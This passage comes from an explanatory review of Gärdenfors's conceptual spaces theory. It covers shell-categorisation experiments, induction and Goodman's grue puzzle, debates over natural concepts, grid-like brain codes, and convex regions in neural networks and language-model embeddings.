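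| Rule | Error, experiment 1 | Majority choices predicted, of 50 | Error, experiment 2 | Majority choices predicted, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.21 | 41.5 | 0.59 | 30 |
| Nearest prototype | 0.27 | 30 | 0.70 | 25 |
| Average distance | 0.32 | 35 | 0.70 | 22 |
| Generalised Voronoi | 0.36 | 30 | 0.67 | 26 |

The nearest-neighbour rule did best in both experiments, though the overall differences in the first were not statistically significant. Gärdenfors and Holmqvist had expected visible examples to favour it, but it also did best when people had to rely on memory. When they divided the second experiment's trials by difficulty, their own rule had a lower error than nearest neighbour in the easy trials (0.52 against 0.57) but a higher one in the difficult trials (0.84 against 0.61). Neither difference was statistically significant.

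In one trial, the examples people most often misclassified while learning were the two that the generalised Voronoi rule also misclassifies. The nearest-neighbour rule cannot misclassify an example it has stored, so Gärdenfors and Holmqvist counted these errors as evidence against it. But both examples were near the category boundary, where imperfect memory would produce errors under almost any rule.

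The results give little support to prototype averaging. They also can't show that learning requires geometry, because all four rules measured distances in the same space. If people use nearest neighbours, their categories need not be convex, since a category can consist of separate patches around scattered examples.

### Induction at three levels

Gärdenfors sees induction as closely related to concept formation, because both generalize from a few observations to unseen cases. In a 1992 paper, he argues that there is no single problem of induction, since what counts as an observation depends on the level of description.

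At the linguistic level, an observation is a sentence, and induction leads from particular sentences to general ones. The logical positivists, who wanted to analyse science with formal logic, worked at this level. They ran into difficulty because logic treats all predicates alike. In the philosopher Carl Hempel's paradox of confirmation, "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a white shoe seems to confirm that ravens are black.

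At the conceptual level, an observation places an object at a point in a space. Gärdenfors proposed restricting inductive inferences to properties that correspond to convex regions. This excludes "non-raven", which covers everything around the region for ravens. "Non-black" is harder to exclude because black is at one tip of the colour spindle, and cutting off a tip can leave a convex solid. A second, more difficult kind of induction at this level is discovering new dimensions, as when Newton separated mass from weight.

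At the subconceptual level, an observation is raw input from receptors, and the problem is to reduce it to a manageable number of dimensions. Gärdenfors and Christian Balkenius used self-organising maps, neural networks that place similar inputs close together on a line or surface. They tried the maps on 44 parasitic wasps, each described by twelve variables and a species name. They used separate maps for body proportions, other physical features, ecology and names.

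Links between the maps recorded correlations between domains. The strength of a link reflected how probable a location on one map was, given a location on another. After training, the network could identify a wasp's species from its measurements. With 20 units on each map it classified 43 of the 44 wasps correctly, and with 50 it classified all of them. But 50 units is more than the number of wasps, so the perfect score may be memorisation. Gärdenfors reported no detailed test on new wasps. He also admitted that he might not be able to say which features of the wasps the maps represented.

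Correlations of this kind let people infer much more from a concept than from a single property. Someone who learns that a thing is a bird can infer that it probably has feathers, wings and a beak, but could infer little from learning only that it is red. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors propose that people find a concept more coherent when its domains vary together more closely. This would help explain why natural kinds seem more coherent than artefacts.

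### Grue

The hardest test of the convexity rule is a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the two generalizations imply different colors for emeralds first examined from t onward. Goodman asked why "green" is projectible, meaning fit to be extended to new cases, and "grue" is not.

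Gärdenfors answered that grue is not convex in a space of colour and time. Suppose green covers hues from 100 to 180, blue covers hues from 180 to 260, and t is 10. A stone of hue 110 examined at time 8 is grue, and so is one of hue 190 examined at time 18. A stone halfway between them, of hue 150 and examined at time 13, is not grue, because it is green and examined after t. Green is convex because it covers the same band of hues at all times.

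Täljedal, in *Conceptual Space and Projectibility*, objects that the result depends on the axes. A new scale could match hue before time 10 and equal 360 minus hue from then on, which swaps green and blue. On this scale the two grue stones are at 110 and 170, and their midpoint is 140. At time 13, 140 corresponds to an ordinary hue of 220, which is blue and therefore grue. On the new axes grue is convex and green is not. Gärdenfors had conceded in 1990 that "it is not difficult to construct" such a space, but he excluded it because its dimensions are not natural. Täljedal concludes that convexity is not what rules out grue.

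Convexity still helps, since natural axes alone would allow any scattered region. But Täljedal is right that it cannot solve the puzzle without an independent way of choosing the axes. Gärdenfors looks for one in evolution, arguing that animals that represented their surroundings poorly were at a disadvantage in natural selection, so the basic dimensions are likely to suit the world. People's similarity judgments also favour the usual axes, because a green stone seen tomorrow will look like a green stone seen today.

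Täljedal also argues that some projectible predicates are not convex. A fragile glass is whole under a small impact and broken under a large one, and these states form two separate regions in his diagram. Gärdenfors could reply that the diagram shows the history of one glass, whereas fragility concerns how much force an object can withstand. On that dimension, fragile things occupy a single interval at the low end.

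Täljedal ends by suggesting that grue may be projectible, and that green emeralds fail to confirm it only because confirmation requires someone to observe an emerald both before and after t. This suggestion depends on reading "grue" as a change of colour. On Goodman's definition, no emerald has to change colour, and a green emerald examined before t is already grue.

### Natural concepts or economical ones?

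Even with the axes settled, convexity allows too many regions to count as natural concepts. Douven and Gärdenfors point out that randomly chosen planes through the colour solid always divide it into convex regions, few of which would make sensible colour concepts. They propose that natural concepts are the regions of an optimally designed space. A good system of concepts should not overload memory, and its concepts should cover the domain informatively and fairly evenly. Each concept should have a representative prototype that is easy to tell apart from the others, and people should be able to learn the system from a few examples.

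Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal proposed a measure that makes part of this precise. It adds the similarity of every pair of items in the same category to the dissimilarity of every pair in different categories. For example, suppose four items lie in a row, two close together at each end, with a similarity of 0.9 for the close pairs and 0.1 for all others. Dividing them into the two close pairs scores 1.8 + 3.6 = 5.4. Separating the first item from the other three scores 1.1 + 1.9 = 3.0. Both divisions are convex, but the first is clearly better.

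Douven and Gärdenfors draw most of their evidence from colour. Regier and colleagues used a computer to search for the divisions of 330 colour chips that maximise this score. The resulting divisions into three, four, five and six categories closely resembled those of many languages. Other divisions scored almost as well, which may explain why languages differ. But the researchers had to choose the number of categories themselves, so the result doesn't show how people balance informativeness against memory. Vowels provide some evidence too. A program that placed vowels as far apart as possible accurately predicted the vowel systems of languages with three to six vowels, but made more errors for larger systems.

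This is a better account of which concepts people use, but Sebastian Scholz and Gottfried Vosgerau deny that it is an account of naturalness. Scholz (2023), in *Conceptual Spaces: A Solution to Goodman's Riddle of Induction?*, argues that convexity can explain people's inductive practice without justifying it. If naturalness depends on human minds, then so does what counts as a good induction, and if it depends on the world, convexity no longer justifies the induction. Appealing to evolution doesn't solve this problem, because a useful way of classifying things may not match the basic structure of reality.

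Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual Spaces: Naturalness or Cognitive Sparseness?*, develop this into a distinction between two problems. The first is to select a small set of usable concepts from the unlimited number of possible ones, which they think Gärdenfors's theory does well. The second is to ensure that the selected concepts correspond to objective divisions in the world. In their example, the concepts "orc" and "wizard" may be as economical and easy to learn as "tiger", so the theory would presumably count them as natural, although no such kinds exist. Scholz and Vosgerau therefore call what the theory describes "cognitive sparseness". They suggest adding an account of how people discover stable features of the world by acting on it, above all through scientific measurement.

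The objection does little damage to the theory as psychology, since people do reason about orcs. It is more serious for the claim to have solved Goodman's puzzle. Gärdenfors can explain why people expect the next emerald to be green, but this doesn't show that they are entitled to expect it. Goodman's own solution offered no deeper guarantee either. He held that "green" is projectible because people have long projected it.

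### From one category to another

Psychologists also study which inductions people find convincing, whether or not they are justified. People who are told that dogs have sesamoid bones (small bones embedded in tendons) are more willing to conclude that wolves have them than that whales do. This is category-based induction, in which people extend a property from one category to another. In 2020, Matías Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors published a model of it that uses conceptual spaces.

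In such a space, wolves are close to dogs and whales are far from them, so the conclusion about wolves is much stronger than the one about whales. Salience weights could also vary with the kind of property. For a property connected with swimming, a reasoner might give more weight to habitat, which would bring whales closer to fish.

Osta Vélez (2020), in *Inference and the structure of concepts*, reports that the model predicts most of the known empirical properties of category-based induction, makes some new predictions, and incorporates some earlier psychological theories. This is a good result for a theory designed mainly to represent concepts, but reproducing known patterns is a weaker test than predicting new ones. A model based on shared features would also make dogs more similar to wolves than to whales, so testing the new predictions is a better way to look for evidence that people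 reason with distances in particular.

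## How the book was received and used

The first reviewers were interested mainly in what *Conceptual Spaces* could do for artificial intelligence. In 2001, researchers in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that puts facts and concepts into a form a computer can reason with, were stuck. They wrote concepts into programs by hand, and a small change in the intended meaning of one term could make a whole system fail. Programs that learned from large databases had trouble with abstract concepts that didn't appear in the data, such as liquidity, which a good summary of financial records may need.

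A computer scientist who reviewed the book for AI researchers that year praised its treatment of concept formation and found the case for convexity persuasive, but thought the book showed only where to look for a way past the impasse. This seems fair, because the book's learning rule divides a space once someone has supplied the dimensions, and for a concept like liquidity, finding them is most of the task.

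Labuschagne, a computer scientist at the University of Otago who reviewed the book in 2005, was more impressed. He compared its theory with one by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which the brain first forms a picture-like copy of the sensory input, then sorts it into categories and finally attaches words to them. The second step had always been hard to explain, because the input varies continuously and categories are discrete. Labuschagne thought the Voronoi tessellation supplied the missing mechanism.

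Labuschagne's point does not depend on prototypes, because the nearest-neighbour rule, which did better in the shell experiments, would also turn a continuous range into categories. But he overstated the case when he called the book "a stunning blow" to philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who held that brains respond only to the formal properties of their internal states and never to meaning as such. Comparing distances is itself a formal operation, and a computer can do it without understanding what the points stand for.

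### Regions and judgments

Gauker (2007), in *A critique of the similarity space theory of concepts*, raised a more basic objection to both Gärdenfors and the philosopher Paul Churchland. He argued that thinking consists of judgments, such as the judgment that a certain dog is brown, and that concepts are the components of judgments. Since regions of a similarity space cannot be components of judgments, he concluded that concepts are not regions. Gauker allowed that similarity spaces may still model a kind of representation that involves no concepts, as when someone might see that two shades are close without judging anything about either.

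If judging that a dog is brown means locating it as a point in the region for brown, the point's location alone doesn't determine which judgment the thinker is making. The same point also lies in the regions for "dark" and "coloured", and in countless regions that no word names, but the thinker isn't making all of those judgments at once. Other judgments don't place a point in a region. Someone who judges "If the dog is wet, it has been outside" isn't committed to the dog being wet or to its having been outside. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" combine the same three concepts but differ in meaning.

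Gärdenfors has an answer to the last example. Chapter 5 of *Conceptual Spaces* treats the meaning of a word as a structure in the speaker's mind, and his 2014 book *The Geometry of Meaning* extends this to sentences, which he takes to express events. An event typically has an agent, a patient, a force vector and a result vector. When Oscar pulls a sled up a hill, Oscar is the agent, the sled is the patient, the force vector represents the pull, and the result vector represents the sled's change of place. Swapping the dog and the cat exchanges the agent and the patient, so the new sentence expresses a different event.

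This semantics also assigns a kind of region to each class of words. Gärdenfors proposes that every content word except a noun refers to a single domain. For example, "push" describes a pattern of forces and "heat" a change in temperature. He predicts that no verb means "walk and burn", which would need two domains, or "crawl or run", whose region would not be convex. The preposition "on" belongs to the domain of force, because a thing on another presses against it and gets support from it.

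Gärdenfors offers the rule as a guess that helps children learn words, and he isn't certain how far it extends. An adverb like "very" belongs to no particular domain. He also concedes that much depends on how one describes abstract domains. "Ripe", for example, seems to involve colour, taste and softness, yet he lists ripeness as a property alongside colour and taste. If every such adjective can have its own domain, the rule excludes very little. Prepositions again raise the problem of choosing a betweenness relation. The region outside a circle is not convex if betweenness is defined by straight lines, so he uses polar coordinates to make "outside" convex.

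The event model gives thoughts an internal structure, but that structure is the same whether someone judges that Oscar pulled the sled, imagines it or wonders about it. Gärdenfors thinks truth conditions do little to explain how minds understand words, so he needs some other account of what makes a judgment correct or mistaken.

### Combining regions through grammar

Bolt, Coecke and colleagues (2017) give a more formal reply in *Interacting Conceptual Spaces I*, using grammar to combine convex regions into the meanings of phrases and sentences. In their algebra, each word has a type. A noun has type n, and a transitive verb has type nʳ s nˡ, meaning that it yields a sentence, s, once it has a noun on each side. In "chickens cross roads", the types in order are n (nʳ s nˡ) n. The first n cancels with nʳ and the last with nˡ, which leaves s. The same cancellations show how to combine the words'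 meanings.

A noun's meaning is a convex region, and a transitive verb's meaning is a convex set of triples, each consisting of a subject, an outcome and an object. The meaning of the sentence is the set of outcomes that the verb allows for some subject in the first noun's region and some object in the second's. As a toy example, suppose that only the temperature of coals and soup matters. Coals range from 200 to 400 degrees and soup from 20 to 60, and "warm" raises the object's temperature by a tenth of the subject's temperature minus the object's. "Coals warm soup" then covers rises from (200 − 60)/10 = 14 degrees to (400 − 20)/10 = 38. "Soup warms coals" covers changes from −38 to −14 degrees, so word order affects the meaning as it should.

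The resulting sentence meaning is always convex. Any two outcomes in it are each produced by a subject and an object, which gives two triples in the verb's set. That set is convex, so it also contains every triple between those two. The subject and object regions are convex too, so they contain the subject and object of every such triple. Every outcome between the original two is therefore part of the sentence's meaning.

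If Gauker's claim is that regions cannot combine into structured wholes, this construction answers it well. It works less well for logic. The overlap of two convex regions is always convex, so "and" causes no difficulty, but "or" and "not" do. "Coals warm soup" excludes outcomes below 14 degrees and above 38, which form two separate regions, so the sentence's negation has no convex meaning. General judgments and conditionals also need some further device.

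Gärdenfors could assign these operations to the symbolic level and let regions give the symbols their meaning. This fits his view that the three levels describe one system, but he would be conceding part of Gauker's point, since the components of a judgment would then be symbols connected to regions. The difference between judging a thought and entertaining it is less of a problem for him, because a theory on which people think in sentences also has to explain it.

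### Concepts and the brain's grid code

Neuroscientists took up the theory because the brain already has a system for representing space. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is at a particular location. Grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex fire at many locations that form a hexagonal pattern. A brain scanner can't pick out single cells, but it can detect an overall signal that is stronger when a person moves along one of the pattern's axes than between two of them. The axes are 60 degrees apart, so the signal should vary with direction θ roughly as cos(6(θ − φ)), where φ is the orientation of the grid. If φ is 10 degrees, the signal peaks at 10, 70, 130 degrees and so on, and is lowest halfway between these peaks.

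Constantinescu and colleagues (2016), in *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Gridlike Code*, looked for this signal in a space of birds whose two dimensions were neck length and leg length. A bird that changed shape on a screen moved through the space in a direction fixed by the ratio of the change in its neck to the change in its legs. Participants first learned which Christmas symbols went with certain birds. In the scanner, according to a later study, *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, they watched a bird change for one second, imagined the change continuing in the same direction for four more, and then chose the symbol it would have led to.

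The hexagonal signal appeared in several regions, including the entorhinal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and these were mostly the same regions that are active when people navigate physical space. The signal was consistent across sessions less than an hour apart and more than a week apart, so it was probably not a chance pattern in one set of scans. The entorhinal cortex is difficult to scan. In notes on the published brain map, Constantinescu explains that the map merges two versions of the data because the cleaning procedure that improved the signal there weakened it elsewhere.

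*Navigating cognition* (Bellmund, Gärdenfors and colleagues, 2018), a review in *Science*, combined the theory of conceptual spaces with research on navigation in rodents. It proposed that the hippocampal–entorhinal system provides a geometric code for thought as well as for place. Gärdenfors wrote it with colleagues including the neuroscientist Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of grid cells. The Max Planck Society's press release, *Navigating our thoughts*, presented the proposal as fact: "Humans think using their brain's navigation system". The review put forward a framework and reported no new experiment that could establish that claim.

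The bird study shows that the brain can treat a learned, non-spatial set of items somewhat like a map. This is evidence that similarity can be represented by distance and direction, as the book's geometry requires, but not that concepts are convex regions, because the symbols marked single locations and nobody had to learn a category with a boundary. The researchers also chose the two dimensions and trained people to move through them, whereas a concept such as dog or apple has many more dimensions, and the learner isn't told in advance what they are.

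A grid-like signal also need not come from a system specialised for space. In *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells*, Mok and Love (2019) applied a general learning algorithm that groups similar inputs into clusters. It produced grid-like patterns in navigation tasks, where the possible inputs are spread fairly evenly. Conceptual tasks can have more dimensions, and their examples are sparser. In those tasks, the algorithm's representations were closer to human conceptual knowledge and need not look like a grid. If this is right, a hexagonal signal may reveal more about the evenness of the bird space than about concepts in general. The vowel study, according to its title, found non-hexagonal dynamics, although Gärdenfors considers convexity well supported for vowels.

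Later work has also made it less clear what the grid-like code does. Viganò, Rubino and colleagues (2021), in *The neural representation of absolute direction during mental navigation in conceptual spaces*, found a separate code for direction in the medial parietal cortex, and its strength predicted how people compared the items. This links a spatial signal to judgments of meaning more directly than the hexagonal pattern alone does. Yu, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, had people learn the positions of several targets, then rotated them all together without warning. People adapted quickly by using the targets' relative positions. The grid-like code rotated only after their behaviour had changed, so it can hardly have caused the quick adaptation.

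None of this undermines the theory as psychology, since the spaces it describes need not resemble anything in the brain. Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016), in *Spaces in the Brain*, point out that the receptors in the eye code colour as a cube, not a spindle, and that nothing in sensory physiology corresponds to the circle of hues. They argue that psychological spaces arise from neural ones when the brain reduces the number of dimensions but preserves similarity. They acknowledge that the neural counterpart of most psychological spaces is unknown.

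### Convex regions in neural networks

An artificial neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, or a point in a space of hundreds of dimensions. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, asked whether the categories in such spaces are convex. They studied five networks, which processed photographs, text, spoken digits, images of blood cells and movement data from wrist sensors. They defined a category as the set of inputs that the network assigned to one class, correctly or not.

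They measured convexity in two ways. For the Euclidean measure, they drew a straight line between the points for two members of a class, took ten evenly spaced points on it and ran each through the rest of the network. The score is the proportion that the network put in the same class. For the graph measure, they linked every input to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path between two members through these links. The score is the proportion of intermediate inputs that belong to the class. The graph measure allows for curved arrangements of data, in which a straight line may pass through places where no real input lies.

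Both measures were well above chance in all five networks. (For the graph measure, random labels would score about 0.25 with four classes and 0.001 with a thousand.) Scores generally rose after fine-tuning, which is further training on the particular classes. But part of this result follows from the networks' design. The last layer gives each class a score that is linear in the point's coordinates and chooses the class with the highest score, so each class is convex there whatever the network has learned, for the same reason that a Voronoi cell is convex. The informative results come from earlier layers and from the graph measure, which fell short of 1 even in the last layer.

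Tětková and colleagues also tested the idea that convexity helps learning. The network tended to recognise members of a class more often after fine-tuning if the class had been more convex beforehand. The correlations were 0.22 for the graph measure and 0.24 for the Euclidean one, so convexity accounts for only about 5 or 6% of the variation, although the researchers describe the association as strong. Some of the association could reflect how distinctive the classes are. If zebras look unlike everything else, a network may both give them a convex region and learn to name them easily.

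The study later appeared in *Nature Communications*, and Tětková made a bolder claim in public. Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, quotes her as saying that the principle that helps humans form and share concepts also shapes how machines learn. The experiments measured only machines, so the claim about humans depends on Gärdenfors's theory and the evidence for it, such as Jäger's colour study.

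Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used data on human behaviour in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*. They found that more convex representations in vision networks tended to agree better with the similarity relations that people use. Training a network to agree with people generally made its categories more convex, but training it for convexity had inconsistent effects on agreement. Convexity may therefore accompany a human-like organisation of concepts without producing it.

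### Archetypes in a vision model

Interpretability researchers, who study what the numbers inside a network represent, often assume that each concept is a direction in the network's space. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from this assumption in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of DINOv2, a vision model that learned from unlabelled images. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of the model's internal states as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. It used eight of the dictionary's 32,000 entries for each small patch of an image and reproduced more than 88% of the variation in the states.

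Entries used for the same task pointed in more similar directions than the assumption of independence predicts, and the patches of a single image formed a connected, low-dimensional cloud. Fel and colleagues proposed that each patch is instead a sum of mixtures of archetypes. A patch might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. Concepts would then be bounded convex regions near archetypes, an idea they trace to Gärdenfors. The sets of archetypes work much like his domains, and the archetypes are somewhat like his prototypes, except that they lie at the corners of a region rather than near its centre.

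They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of another. Its mathematical basis is the attention head, which outputs a weighted average of vectors, using nonnegative weights that sum to 1. If one head averages (0, 0) and (4, 0), its output lies on the line segment between them. If another averages (0, 0) and (0, 2), the sum of the two outputs can lie anywhere in a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high. The rectangle is convex, so some convexity comes from the architecture, as it does in the last layer of Tětková's networks. The hypothesis fits the departures from independent directions, but other kinds of structure might produce them too.

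One of their findings fits Gärdenfors's account of natural concepts less well. The model relied on "Elsewhere" concepts to classify images, and these respond to every part of an image except the object in question. Such a concept resembles "non-raven", the sort of predicate he introduced convexity to exclude. Few people would call it natural, though it may still be useful to a network and may even occupy a convex region of the network's space.

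### Getting a conceptual space out of a language model

The third use of the theory in AI is closest to the book's constructive aim. In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) wanted to place items on dimensions such as sweetness without asking people to rate them. They used a language model to turn "banana" into one vector and "a very sweet food", a prototype for the high end of the dimension, into another. They then measured the banana's sweetness by how closely the two vectors matched.

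The method hardly worked at first, because the model put general descriptions in a different part of its space from the names of foods. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 123 properties, such as "long river", each with seven examples and four properties that the examples lacked. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated this material. The researchers tested the method on 590 foods with known values for sweetness, saltiness, sourness, bitterness, fattiness and umami. With Llama3-8B, a fairly small model, fine-tuning raised the average score for ranking the foods from 53.5 to 72.4. Adding training on rankings of rocks, smells and music raised it only to 72.6. When asked directly which of two foods had more of a quality, with a few examples in the prompt, the same model scored 51.2.

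This is an advance on collecting similarity judgments by hand, and it addresses the practical complaint that conceptual spaces take too much work to build. But the researchers chose the six dimensions beforehand, so the method doesn't solve the harder problem of discovering which dimensions matter. The test also covered only the order of foods on each dimension, and ranking bananas, cucumbers and cakes correctly by sweetness doesn't show how far apart they are.

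Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, tested how well a language model's space matches individual people's concepts. They collected short personal definitions of concepts from 125 people, converted the definitions into vectors, and used the vectors to predict which things each person would include under a concept. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and a ceiling of 89.3% set by people's own consistency. The vectors therefore captured something about individual people's concepts, but their accuracy was only about a third of the way from guessing to the ceiling.
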